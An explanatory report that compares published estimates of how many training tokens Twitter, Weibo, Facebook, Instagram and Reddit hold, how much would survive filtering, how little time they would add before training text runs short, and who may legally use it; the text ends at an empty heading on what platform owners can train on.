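# How much AI training text social media holds

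## What is counted, and three views of its value

People have written posts and comments on Twitter (now X), Facebook, Instagram, Weibo and Reddit for about twenty years. Developers could in principle use that text to train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model by adjusting it until it is good at predicting a very large body of text, the training set. Most training text so far has come from the open web, and some researchers expect developers to run short of it within a few years. Social media is one place they might look next. Published estimates run from less than one trillion tokens for Reddit to about 140 trillion for Facebook. Private messages and email contain even more text, but the people who make these estimates list them separately, along with transcribed video.

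### Tokens, stock and flow

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, or four bytes of plain text. A May 2024 post on the blog Educating Silicon, which tried to estimate the total amount of text in the world, used 0.75 words per token. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) used 0.8 in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI that they rewrote with new estimates in 2024. The difference is too small to matter for such rough estimates. The language of the text matters more. In the samples that Villalobos and colleagues tested, a token covered about four characters of English books but only two to three characters of Chinese poetry, which affects any token count for Weibo.

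The bytes-per-token figure also converts storage size into a token count. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the example of a petabyte of cleaned English text (10^15 bytes), which holds about 250 trillion tokens (250T).

The stock of a platform is all the text that has accumulated on it by a given date, and the flow is the text its users add in a year. The raw stock includes duplicates, spam and poor writing, and the usable stock is what remains after filtering these out. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from experiments on web pages that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. Those experiments did not cover social media posts, so the share for a platform could well be lower.

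The indexed web is the set of public pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues put its raw stock at about 510T tokens, with an interval from 130T to 2,100T. A closed platform, such as Facebook, Instagram or X, shows most of its content only to users who log in, while Reddit is mostly open and indexed. Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that does not collect pages behind a login. Much of social media is therefore missing from it, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), so the platforms' text would mostly add to what developers already have.

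### The counting formula

Nearly every estimate multiplies three numbers:

stock in tokens = original posts per day × tokens per post × days

An original post contains new text, unlike a repost. Some estimates start with the number of users and the posts each user makes, rather than the total number of posts, but the arithmetic is the same.

A hypothetical platform whose users make 2 million posts a day, half of them reposts, gains 1 million original posts a day. If the average post has 15 words, or 20 tokens, the flow is 20 million tokens a day, or 7.3 billion a year. Ten years at that rate give a raw stock of 73 billion tokens (0.073T). If posts survive filtering at the same rate as web pages, the usable stock is between 7 and 29 billion tokens.

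Errors in the inputs multiply too. Failing to remove reposts doubles the estimate from 73 billion tokens to 146 billion. Also assuming 30 words per post raises it to 292 billion, which is four times too high. If the platform had grown steadily from nothing to 1 million original posts a day over the ten years, the true stock would be about half of 73 billion.

The number of posts per day is easy to get wrong because platforms rarely publish it in the form the formula needs. In 2023 X reported 500 million posts a day, but according to Social Media Today these were 100 million original posts, 100 million replies, and 300 million quotes and reposts. The 2026 figure was 350 million "daily posts". SpaceX, which now owns X, defines that term in the glossary of its share-sale prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The definition includes replies, reposts, media,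 and apparently also what users do with the company's chatbot, Grok. It may also include posts by AI accounts. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 350 million is new human writing.

### How large training sets are now

Educating Silicon compared everything with the 15T tokens used to train Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. That was a natural comparison at the time, but newer models are trained on at least twice as many tokens.

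In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36T tokens in 119 languages and dialects, a figure Tramel quotes in a public tracker of training data. Meta used about 40T for Llama 4 Scout and 22T for Llama 4 Maverick, according to Nvidia's copy of the model card. The Llama 4 figures include images and video as well as text. Meta describes the overall mixture as more than 30T tokens but doesn't say how much of it is text. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports 32T tokens for the smaller of its two new models and 33T for the larger. Open collections have reached a similar size. Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) offer 30T tokens of web text in almost 200 languages.

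The disclosed sets run to roughly 30T to 40T tokens, a little more than twice Llama 3's 15T. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown faster up to 2024, by about 2.4-fold a year, and at that pace 15T would have become some 86T by 2026. But OpenAI and Google did not report the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and the largest sets in use may be ones that no company has described.

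Developers who disclose the size of their training data usually don't disclose its contents. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases of models with downloadable weights. For 37 of them, the developers stated the size of the data well enough to meet the audit's standard, but only three releases met the standard for describing which domains the text came from. Readers can't tell from such documents how many tokens of social media a model was trained on. Meta's model card for Llama 4 lists publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook but doesn't give their quantity.

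A training set can contain the same text several times, while a count of original posts in principle has no repeats. FineWeb, an open collection of English web pages, has 15T tokens, the same as Llama 3's training set, but Educating Silicon estimates that removing all duplicates would leave 3T to 4T. A platform with 15T tokens of unfiltered posts might therefore hold more distinct text than a 15T-token training set.

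### Three views of what the text is worth

The simplest view is that closed platforms hold a reserve of text comparable to today's training sets, or a good deal larger. Its main source is Educating Silicon. The post estimates that there are at most 100T to 200T tokens of public text worth training on, and about as much again on three platforms: 11T on Twitter, 38T on Weibo and 140T on Facebook. The platform total of about 189T is around five times the size of the largest disclosed training sets. Facebook accounts for three quarters of it, so the claim is only as reliable as the Facebook estimate. Twitter would be a modest supplement to a training set of 33T or 36T tokens, and Weibo would be about the same size as one.

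Educating Silicon argues that people who forecast AI progress should know how much of this text exists, but it does not recommend using any of it. The post treats Facebook posts as private data and calls such data "clearly off limits to responsible private actors", while noting that intelligence agencies or less scrupulous groups might think otherwise. It describes tweets as "weird text", of which a reasonable fraction could be useful. If each generation of models needs ten times the data of the last, as the post assumes, companies that do not use private text will have to rely heavily on synthetic data, meaning text that models generate.

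A commenter in an online forum guessed at an even larger reserve, with about ten organisations each able to gather more than 200T tokens. The threshold came from a common rule of thumb, 20 tokens of training text for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model, which gives 200T for a model with ten trillion parameters. Most of the 200T would come from copies of the web and from video. The commenter put ten years of Weibo at about 3T and capped the social media text that any one organisation could realistically collect at 10T, because rival companies hold it and it is very sensitive. The guess is therefore evidence for large reserves in general but, if anything, evidence against a large reserve in social media posts.

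Epoch AI's researchers accept that the reserve is real but doubt that it would help for long. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), summarising their rewritten paper, estimate that there are about 300T tokens of public text good enough for training, after allowing for repeated training on the same text. They expect developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets keep growing. In the paper itself, they extrapolate from a few platforms to all closed content sites and get on the order of 1,000T tokens, with a similar amount in messaging apps. Together, these two sources would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half because demand grows so quickly.

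Villalobos and colleagues also doubt that developers could use the text in practice. Users posted without expecting anyone to train AI on their words, so training on them would be a grave breach of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Companies with competing interests each hold part of the text, so no single training run is likely to include all of it. The text is also "probably substantially lower" in quality than web pages. This last point is plausible, but they don't measure it, and their experimental evidence on filtering comes from the web. In a closing statement on the paper's impact, they still call platform and messaging data a potentially "significant and valuable resource", with risks that may outweigh the benefits.

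The companies that own the text describe its value differently. They have access to new writing that others lack, which they sell or keep for themselves. Reddit, for example, holds only 0.6T tokens by Villalobos and colleagues' estimate, far less than Facebook or Twitter, yet AI companies pay for its text under data licences, contracts that let another company use a platform's posts, usually for a fee. Fortune (2024) described AI companies as signing deals to tap the "steady flow of sentences" from Reddit's forums. The newsletter Active Trader Daily, citing Reddit's prospectus, puts the total value of the contracts at $203 million. These deals suggest that buyers care less about volume than about getting recent discussion, or legal cover for text they could otherwise scrape.

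SpaceX, which both owns X and trains AI models, argues that the platform's data is valuable. It acquired X in February 2026 along with xAI, the company that develops Grok. In its prospectus, SpaceX calls X a "data engine" for AI, and Social Media Today quotes a passage that attributes Grok's approach to "continuous, proprietary access to real-time data inflows". Elsewhere, SpaceX says access to real-time data on X helps give it "a significant strategic advantage". These are untested statements of belief, and a prospectus is meant to sell shares. Social Media Today is sceptical, pointing to complaints that bots and political influence operations dominate the platform.

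Another reason to doubt that the SpaceX claim is about training data is that a chatbot can look up this morning's posts when it answers a question, without being trained on them. Much of the "freshness" that the company advertises could come from these lookups. Twitter also gains only about 1T tokens a year, on Educating Silicon's figures, which is small next to a modern training set. An owner could value X highly for its live feed and still place little value on twenty years of old tweets.

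Nobody appears to have published a new platform-by-platform estimate in 2025 or 2026. The prospectus gives a post count but no token count, and the recent work on training data concerns the web or the models themselves. The debate still relies on numbers from 2024, some of which are based on much older platform statistics.

The remaining disputes are over how many tokens exist, how much each is worth for training, and who may use them. The quantity matters most for Educating Silicon, because without Facebook the reserve shrinks to 49T tokens, not far above a single current training set. Villalobos and colleagues could accept the blog's totals and still disagree, since they think a token from a closed platform is worth less than one from the web and that no developer could gather them all. Permission matters most to Reddit and SpaceX, because a modest amount of text can be worth a great deal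 to its owner if competitors cannot get it.

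## How many tokens each platform holds

The table shows the published estimates of each platform's raw stock. The last column is the product of the inputs listed in Villalobos and colleagues' appendix. For all four platforms, this product is lower than the total they report.

| Platform | Educating Silicon | Villalobos and colleagues | The same, from the printed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 140T | 100T | 68T |
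| Weibo | 38T | – | – |
| Twitter | 11T | 17T | 12T |
| Instagram | – | 8T | 3T to 6T |
| Reddit | – | 0.6T | 0.03T |
| Total | 189T | 126T | about 85T |

The totals cover different platforms. For Facebook and Twitter, which appear in both sets, one set totals 151T and the other 117T. The only other figure is the online commenter's 3T for Weibo. Villalobos and colleagues expect their figures to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. The Twitter figures are more accurate than that, because researchers have measured the platform's text directly.

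### Twitter

Educating Silicon starts from the 500 million tweets a day that Twitter reported in 2014, the latest figure its author could find, and subtracts 25% for bots. The remaining 375 million tweets, at 6 words each, come to about 0.8T words a year. Ten years at that rate gives 8T words, or 11T tokens.

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues used the same 500 million tweets a day, assumed 10 to 50 words per tweet, and reported 2T to 20T words a year. Those inputs give 1.8T to 9.1T. In the 2024 version they instead assumed 300 million users who each post 1.3 times a day, at 7 tokens a post. That gives 1.0T tokens a year and 12T over the twelve years they count, but they reported 1.5T and 17T.

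The estimate of 6 words per tweet is too low. It is based on 33 characters, a figure Twitter released in 2018 that Educating Silicon treats as the average length. According to Alternative Press' *Tweets are shorter despite 280-character limit*, 33 characters was the most common length, and it applied only to tweets in English. In 2017, Twitter had given 34 characters for English and 15 for Japanese, which Hale (2017), in *Twitter trials 280 characters*, repeats as the length of "most" tweets. *Typical tweet shorter since character length doubled*, a news agency story, calls 33 characters both "typical" and "average", and wording like that may have caused the mistake.

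The average is well above the most common length because a minority of tweets are very long. Alternative Press reports that 12% of tweets in 2018 had more than 140 characters. Those tweets add at least 17 characters to the average, half of the supposed average. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2020), in *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit*, found the same pattern in a 1% sample of tweets from 2017 to 2019. The most common length stayed between 25 and 30 characters throughout, but 9% of English tweets were exactly 140 characters long before Twitter doubled its limit in November 2017.

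*Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011) used a dataset of 46.1 billion words in 4.59 billion tweets, an average of about 10 words per tweet. Educating Silicon's author also suspected that Twitter's 33-character figure was too low, having found an average of 31.6 words in a sample from a personal feed, but kept it because it came from Twitter.

The post count has the opposite problem, because Educating Silicon does not remove retweets. In *Just Another Day on Twitter*, Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023) collected every public tweet from a 24-hour period in September 2022, fetching each one ten minutes after it was posted. They got 375 million tweets, by coincidence the same number that Educating Silicon uses, but 50.7% were retweets. The rest were replies (24.2%), standalone tweets (20.8%) and quotes, which are retweets with a comment added (4.3%),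 so about 185 million tweets contained new text.

A byte count avoids both problems because it requires neither the number of posts nor their length. The GDELT Project's *Visualizing A Decade Of Twitter's Evolution* reports 12.8 GB of new text on a typical day in 2022, after removing retweets, user names and links. At four bytes per token, that is 3.2 billion tokens a day, or 1.2T a year. Educating Silicon's inputs give 3.0 billion tokens a day, which is close because its two errors almost cancel. It uses about twice as many tweets as it should and about half as many tokens per tweet. With about 400 million tweets a day, half of them retweets, 12.8 GB is 64 bytes, or 16 tokens, per original tweet.

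The 2024 paper's figure of 7 tokens per tweet probably works for a similar reason. Villalobos and colleagues took it from an earlier edition of the same review, the GDELT Project's *Visualizing Twitter's Evolution 2012-2020*. In mid-2020, users posted about 15 GB of new text a day in just under 500 million tweets, an average of 7.5 tokens per tweet when retweets are counted. This average gives the right total only if it is multiplied by the number of all tweets, and 300 million users posting 1.3 times a day produce roughly that number.

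GDELT's figures have weaknesses too. They come from a random 1% sample, although the GDELT Project had earlier found that the sample and the complete stream moved together. Only 43% of tweets in 2022 were in English, and the rule of four bytes per token is less reliable for other languages. At three bytes per token, the flow would be 1.6T tokens a year. The count also includes bots. Pfeffer and colleagues found that nearly 20% of active accounts looked automated, and removing 25% of the text, as Educating Silicon does, would reduce the yearly flow from 1.2T to 0.9T tokens.

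Twitter's total text is the sum of what users added each year, and that amount has varied a good deal. Leetaru (2019), in *Twitter users mostly retweet politicians and celebrities. That's a big change*, estimated new text at 20.5 GB a day in 2013 and just over 10.5 GB a day at the end of 2018. Over that period, tweets fell from 500 million to 320 million a day, and the share of retweets, which was 20% at the start of 2012, passed 50%. The pandemic temporarily pushed new text back up to 15 GB a day. These figures suggest an average of 14 or 15 GB a day between 2012 and early 2022, or about 13T tokens for the decade.

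The only figure for the years since then is 350 million posts a day, which Social Media Today quotes from SpaceX's filing and which includes reposts and Grok activity. If 40% to 50% of these posts contain new text, as in the breakdowns for 2022 and 2023, and each of those still has 16 tokens, they add 0.8T to 1.0T tokens a year. The flow may be higher because paying users can now write much longer posts. Adding almost five years at that rate to the 13T gives a raw stock of about 17T tokens at the end of 2026. Both published estimates are therefore reasonable for Twitter, despite being based on unreasonable inputs.

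An outsider would find less than that on the site. Pfeffer and colleagues estimate that about 900 billion public tweets remained in October 2022. If 50% to 60% of them have new text, they hold 7T to 9T tokens. They also guess that users had sent close to 3 trillion tweets in all, which would mean two thirds had disappeared through deletions, bans and private accounts. That total looks high, since GDELT's daily counts add up to only about 1.5 trillion for the decade from 2012.

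### Weibo

The two estimates for Weibo, 38T and 3T tokens, differ by a factor of almost thirteen. Both cover ten years, so the gap must come from the number of posts and the number of tokens per post.

Educating Silicon cites a study in which Weibo users posted 0.85 times a day, not counting reposts, and wrote 55 characters per post. It converts the 55 characters to 38 English words and estimates a total of 29T words, or 38T tokens. That total implies about 210 million posts a day and 51 tokens per post. The commenter starts from 64,000 posts a minute, or 92 million a day. The comment gives no post length, but its total of 3T tokens implies only 9 or 10 tokens per post. Educating Silicon's estimate therefore assumes about 2.4 times as many posts over the decade and a little over 5 times as many tokens per post.

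The number of posts is hard to check. Educating Silicon assumes that Weibo had its present audience for the whole decade and that the users in the study were typical. Both assumptions probably make its figure too high. The comment gives no source for the 64,000.

The length is easier to test. According to an analysis by Twitter, a Chinese character conveys more than three times as much meaning as an English one. Fifty-five Chinese characters then correspond to at least 165 English ones, or 30 words, so 38 words is on the high side but possible. However, Educating Silicon then converts these English words into tokens at 0.75 words per token, even though a language model would read the original Chinese. The conversion should instead use the number of Chinese characters per token.

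The exact figures for the Chinese poetry that Villalobos and colleagues tested are 2.1 to 3.2 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). If the unit is characters, a 55-character post has 17 to 26 tokens, and Weibo's stock falls from 38T to between 13T and 20T. But the unit may be bytes, because they use characters and bytes interchangeably elsewhere in the same appendix. That makes no difference in English, but a Chinese character normally takes three bytes. If so, a post has 51 to 79 tokens and the stock is between 39T and 60T.

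Under either reading, 9 or 10 tokens are too few for 55 characters. The commenter's estimate of 3T tokens requires about six characters per token, and none of the tokenizers tested had a ratio close to that. At 17 or more tokens per post, the commenter's post count gives a stock of at least 6T tokens. The inputs are consistent with any total from 6T to 60T, and a figure around 20T would be as defensible as either published one.

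### Facebook

The Facebook estimates, 140T and 100T, look like independent confirmation of each other. They aren't, because they count different things.

Educating Silicon estimates Facebook's total from a 2015 company blog post, which said the platform had 2 trillion searchable posts. With an average of 600 million users over its first decade, that is 0.9 posts per user per day. The author thinks this seems high but applies the same rate to 2015 through 2024, and gets a total of about 6 trillion posts. At 17.5 words each, they hold 105T words, or 140T tokens.

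Educating Silicon gives 140T as the top of its range. It says the number of posts could be anywhere from 2 trillion to 6 trillion, since people seem to post in public much less than they used to. Two trillion posts would hold 47T tokens. The calculation also has an error that lowers the estimate. It uses an average of 1.5 billion users for 2015 to 2024, but Facebook had 1.5 billion at the start of that period and 3 billion at the end. An average of 2.25 billion would raise the total to more than 9 trillion posts and about 220T tokens, if people had kept posting at the old rate.

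Villalobos and colleagues start from the number of users instead. Facebook has 3 billion, who write an average of one post and five comments a month. They took the average lengths, 60 tokens for a post and 26 for a comment, from a sample of 70,000 posts and 200,000 comments that other researchers had collected to predict emotional reactions to posts. They acknowledge that the sample may not be representative. These figures give 190 tokens a month per user and 6.8T a year for the whole platform. They report 10T a year, however, and multiply that by ten to get 100T.

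The 2024 paper's rate of one post a month for 3 billion users gives 360 billion posts in ten years, about a seventeenth of Educating Silicon's 6 trillion. The two token totals are still close because the paper's posts are more than twice as long, at 60 tokens against 23, and comments supply over two thirds of its text. Educating Silicon assumes that the 2 trillion searchable posts don't include replies. The agreement between the totals means little, because with the post lengths swapped, 6 trillion posts would hold 360T tokens and 360 billion posts would hold about 8T.

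Both post counts may be roughly right for their own period. The 2 trillion covers the years up to 2015, when Facebook was at its most popular, and the rate of one post a month describes recent users. Adding 47T tokens for the earlier period to 68T for the ten years since gives about 115T. This leaves out early comments, but the 2 trillion may include many posts with little or no text, such as photos and shared links. Without a byte count for Facebook like GDELT's, a range of 50T to 200T seems about as narrow as the evidence permits.

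Educating Silicon cites one piece of outside support for the 140T figure, a report that Mark Zuckerberg boasted that Meta's user data is "a larger corpus than the entirety of Common Crawl". This is consistent with 140T, since raw Common Crawl has at least 100T tokens. But it shouldn't count as confirmation, because "user data" on Facebook and Instagram includes an enormous quantity of photos and video, so the comparison doesn't show how much text there is.

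### Instagram and Reddit

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Instagram holds 8T tokens from ten years of posts, based on 66,000 posts a minute with 8 to 16 tokens each. They describe this rate as about 100 million posts a year, but it is 95 million a day, or 35 billion a year. The error is only in the wording, since 100 million posts would give about a billion tokens a year and they report 800 billion. However, 35 billion posts a year would give only 280 to 550 billion tokens, or 3T to 6T over ten years. The 8T estimate may still be too low because it leaves out comments, which could easily hold more text than the captions on a site where most posts are pictures.

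The printed totals for Facebook and Twitter are both about 1.5 times what the appendix's figures give, which suggests that the appendix leaves out a conversion step or uses slightly older inputs. The gap is much larger for Reddit, which Villalobos and colleagues included as a check on the others because its posts are public and "accurate statistics are available". They give 60,000 posts a day in 2020, with 48 tokens each, and 500,000 comments a day, with 21 tokens each. That is 13.4 million tokens a day, or 4.9 billion a year. The paper's printed total is 75 billion a year, about 15 times as much.

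The estimate of Reddit's total stock has the same problem, because it is calculated from the annual rate. Activity on Reddit grew steadily from 2011, so Villalobos and colleagues treat its whole history as equal to about seven years at the 2020 rate. At 75 billion tokens a year, that gives 525 billion tokens, which they round up to 600 billion (0.6T). At 4.9 billion a year, it gives 34 billion (0.03T).

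The error is probably in the daily counts. Twitter users wrote about 90 million replies on the day that Pfeffer and colleagues recorded, so they would match Reddit's 500,000 daily comments in about eight minutes. Yet Reddit has a third of Twitter's web traffic, by the 2024 paper's figures, and people go there mostly for discussion. To reach 75 billion tokens a year, Reddit would need about 0.9 million posts and 7.7 million comments a day, which is far more believable for a site of its size. The 0.6T figure is therefore likely to be closer to the truth than 0.03T, although the statistics printed beside it don't support it. Educating Silicon has no Reddit figure for comparison.

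## How much the text would add to training

### From four platforms to all of them

Villalobos and colleagues count 126T tokens on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. To include other platforms, they divide each of the four platforms' tokens by its share of the world's web traffic. Facebook has 100T tokens and 3.6% of the traffic, so the total would be about 3,000T if the rest of the web held as much text per visit. The same calculation gives 1,370T from Twitter, 580T from Instagram and 140T from Reddit. The geometric mean of the four totals (the fourth root of their product) is 760T, which the main text of the paper rounds up to about 1,000T.

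The four results differ twentyfold because the amount of text on a site is not proportional to its traffic. Facebook has 28T tokens for each percentage point of traffic, while Reddit has only 1.4T. Traffic mostly measures reading and watching. Six sites, including Google, YouTube and Baidu, get a third of it, and a visit to a search engine adds no posts to the web.

The answer also depends on how one averages. Adding up the four stocks and dividing by their combined 6.8% of traffic gives about 1,800T. Leaving out Reddit, which is an open site, raises the geometric mean to 1,340T. The method may also count some text twice, because dividing by a share of all traffic gives an estimate for the whole web, including the indexed pages that Villalobos and colleagues count separately. Their tenfold margin of error may therefore be too small.

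### Months gained

One can rebuild the year-and-a-half delay that Villalobos and colleagues expect from the platforms and private messages together. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock has to become 2.4 times as large to last one more year. In general:

years gained = ln(1 + added text ÷ existing text) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Adding the platforms' 760T tokens to the 510T on the indexed web would make the stock 2.5 times as large, which by the formula would delay running out of training text by just over a year. The paper estimates that messages would then increase the total by half, which adds another five or six months by the same formula. The sum matches the paper's estimate of a year and a half. For the platforms alone, however, its appendix gives "a couple years", about twice the formula's result.

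The platforms that anyone has counted would add much less. Adding 126T to 510T increases the stock by a quarter, so it would last three months longer at 2.4-fold annual growth. Educating Silicon's 189T would add a little over four months.

Both figures shrink if demand grows faster. Epoch AI estimates that language training sets grow 3.7-fold a year, based on a list of models that runs to August 2025. The sets companies disclose have grown more slowly, from 15T tokens in 2024 to roughly 36T in 2026, or about 1.55-fold a year.

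| Yearly growth of training sets | 126T added | 189T added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold (disclosed sets, 2024 to 2026) | 6.0 months | 8.6 months |
| 2.4-fold (Villalobos and colleagues) | 3.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 3.7-fold (Epoch AI) | 2.0 months | 2.9 months |

The size of the indexed web affects the delay even more than the growth rate does. At 2.4-fold growth, the 126T would delay the shortage by nine months if the indexed web is at the low end of its interval, 130T, and by less than one month if it is at the high end, 2,100T. Either delay is small next to the six-year range that Villalobos and colleagues give for the shortage.

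These figures also assume that one developer has all the text. Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram, hold 108T tokens by the same estimates, which would give Meta about two and a half extra months. The 17T tokens on X would give its owner two extra weeks.

### How much would survive filtering

The calculation so far treats a token from a post as equal to a token from a web page. If developers threw away the same share of both, the months gained would stay the same, because they depend only on the ratio of post tokens to web tokens, but developers would probably throw away a larger share of the posts.

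The estimate that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is usable is a judgement based mainly on two studies of Common Crawl. In one, filtering removed about 30% of the text. In the other, keeping only a tenth of the raw crawl gave the best results, and repeating that tenth worked as well as adding the rest. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more recent example that falls within the range. To train an open model, the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules removed 85% of them, including everything not in English, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers trained on about a third of those, although their budget of 6T tokens limited how many they could use.

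Some of those rules, such as the one that discards short documents, would remove most of a social network's text. The developers also dropped Wikipedia pages with 25 words or fewer. The median tweet in a collection used for an experiment in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) has only about 30 tokens, or 22 words. (GDELT's average of 16 tokens leaves out links and user names, which may explain the difference.) A developer could get around the length rule by joining a post and its replies into one document. That works well for a Reddit thread, but many tweets get no replies.

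Reddit is the only platform where a filtered collection can be compared with an estimate of the raw stock. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open training set that includes Reddit posts. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, count 76 billion Reddit tokens in version 1.7 of that set, after filtering and deduplication. That is 13% of the 0.6T that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the whole site, near the bottom of the range for web pages. The percentage is rough because the two figures may not cover the same years. But the filtered text alone is more than twice the 0.03T that the inputs printed by Villalobos and colleagues give for Reddit, which rules out that lower figure.

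If 13% of posts and 25% of web text survived, the 126T tokens on the four platforms would shrink to 16T usable tokens, and the 189T to 24T. With training data growing 2.4-fold a year, these would delay the point when training runs out of new text by about seven and ten weeks, respectively. Reddit's users write longer posts than Twitter's and its moderators remove a lot of spam, so 13% may be too high for the other platforms.

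### Training on tweets

Xing and colleagues directly tested how training on tweets affects a model. They took four small models that had already finished training, trained each a little further on tweets from 2021 to 2023, and then trained it briefly on instruction examples. Each set of tweets had only about 1.2 million tokens.

They defined junk in two ways. The first definition was based on engagement and length. Junk tweets had under 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while the comparison tweets had over 100 tokens and no engagement. The second was based on quality. Another model sorted the tweets, marking down clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, and it agreed with human judges 76% of the time. The table gives the scores for one of the four models, Llama 3 8B.

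| Further training on | Science questions | Finding facts in long texts | Harmful compliance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long tweets with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| High-quality tweets | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Low-quality tweets | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

The paper's main result is the gap between junk and the comparison group, 15 points on science questions under the engagement definition. For a developer deciding whether to add tweets at all, the first row is the better comparison. Even the high-quality tweets left the model no better at science questions or long texts, and made it more willing to follow harmful instructions. (Further training on harmless text often has that last effect.)

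Training on short texts seems to have made the model answer briefly. The model trained on short, popular tweets gave no reasoning before 84% of its wrong answers to science questions. Even after instruction training with 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets, it scored 17 points below the original model on science questions.

Popularity harmed reasoning more than shortness did. When Xing and colleagues selected tweets by popularity alone, training on popular tweets gave a reasoning score of 54.1, compared with 70.7 for ignored ones. When they selected by length alone, short tweets gave 65.2 and long ones 75.2. A developer who chose tweets by likes could therefore end up with the worst ones for training.

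These results don't show that tweets would damage a large model trained from scratch. Xing and colleagues took models that were already trained and trained them further only on tweets, whereas a developer would mix tweets into trillions of tokens of other text. Even in the experiment, mixing in better tweets helped. When a fifth of the tweets were high-quality and the rest low-quality, the science score was 77.6, as high as with no tweets. When quality was defined by engagement, the score recovered more gradually and was only 69.3 with half junk. The results are good evidence that unfiltered tweets are poor training text, but weaker evidence about what a small share of well-chosen tweets would do.

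### Adding, removing and rewriting Reddit

A cleaner test is to train the same model from scratch with and without a platform's text. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for Reddit in *DataDecide*, where they trained models on 25 sets of text, including Dolma 1.7 with and without its Reddit posts. The largest models had about a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, with three runs for each set. Their results concern how well small experiments predict larger ones, not what Reddit contributes. They released all the models, so others can compare those trained with and without Reddit. The comparison may not show much, because Reddit is under 4% of Dolma and scores for identical setups had a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

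Held and colleagues offer indirect evidence that variety helps. They compared nine ways of choosing how much of each source in Dolma to use, with models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. The best was a simple rule that spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources and limits repetition, which gives Reddit more weight than its size alone would. This is a reason to include some Reddit text, but the gain came from the whole mixture, and they don't credit it to any one source.

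The developers of Olmo 3 left Reddit out of the main stage of training, except for what Common Crawl had collected. They used it in a later stage, which trains on a smaller amount of high-quality text. For that stage, they chose forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions, which produced 21.6 billion tokens. To test the questions, they trained one model on 5 billion tokens of them and 5 billion of web text, and another on 10 billion tokens of web text. The first model scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and averaged more than 2 points higher on non-science multiple-choice tests.

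This is the clearest measured benefit from social media text, but much of it could come from the question format. Practising multiple-choice questions helps a model with multiple-choice tests, whatever the questions are about. Another set of synthetic questions, generated from web pages, raised the non-science average by 1.9 points, almost as much as the Reddit set. GPT-4o mini may also have added knowledge that was not in the posts. The final mixture contained 5.9 billion tokens of the Reddit questions, a tiny amount compared with the platform totals, and the developers selected the forums carefully.

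How well a site is moderated seems to matter too. *WorldPM* (2025) used data from Quora and Stack Exchange, two question-and-answer sites, to train models to predict which of two answers people prefer. Removing cases where an existing model disagreed with the users' choice improved a 7-billion-parameter model on every benchmark for Quora, but helped much less for Stack Exchange, which has stricter quality control. Predicting preferences is a different task from learning to write, but the result suggests that no single figure for the share of usable text would fit all social media.

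### Conversation, recent events and AI-written posts

Social media conversations in many languages made up half of the 780 billion tokens in the training set of PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model. That half was about 390 billion tokens, equal to roughly two thirds of the estimated raw stock of Reddit. PaLM shows that a capable model can learn from such a mixture, but not whether the conversations helped more than additional web pages or books would have.

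The argument for training on posts is that people use them to ask and answer questions, argue, joke, use slang, and react to events within minutes, all of which is rarer elsewhere. Educating Silicon describes Twitter as "high signal-to-noise once you get used to it". Good Reddit answers have also served as a standard for judging other text. The filter that picks out high-quality web pages for Olmo 3 was trained partly on ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

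However, a short post often makes little sense without the conversation or picture it refers to, and users write the same greetings, slogans and advertisements millions of times. Villalobos and colleagues would expect a model trained on books to do better than one trained only on YouTube comments. This is an intuition about a rather extreme case, but the experiments with tweets are consistent with it. Filtering and rewriting can fix much of the problem, but they lose most of the volume that made the platforms attractive.

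AI-written posts make the newest text harder to use. The platform estimates don't measure how much of the text is AI-written. Educating Silicon's deduction for bots doesn't separate AI-written tweets from other automated ones, and Villalobos and colleagues leave AI-generated text out of their model of how much people write online. They cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024. If users had posted one-fortieth of that output on Twitter, it would have roughly matched the site's new text in 2022, which was about 2.4 billion words a day.

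Training repeatedly on model output can make later models' writing more uniform, although mixing in human text reduces the effect. About four fifths of Twitter's 17T tokens date from before the end of 2022 and largely avoid this problem. The rest covers recent events, but a developer would have to separate the human posts from the AI-written ones.

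## Who may use the text

A developer can get social media posts by owning the platform, paying for a licence, or collecting them without permission. Owners have the most text, since nearly all of the 126T tokens that Villalobos and colleagues count are on Meta's platforms and X. The best-known licences cover Reddit, which holds less than 1% of the total. Outsiders without a licence can still copy some public pages, but platforms are restricting access to those pages and suing companies that get around the restrictions.

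Users generally keep the copyright to what they write, but they give the platform permission to use their posts when they sign up. Whether that permission covers AI training depends on the platform's terms and local privacy law.

### What the owners can train on

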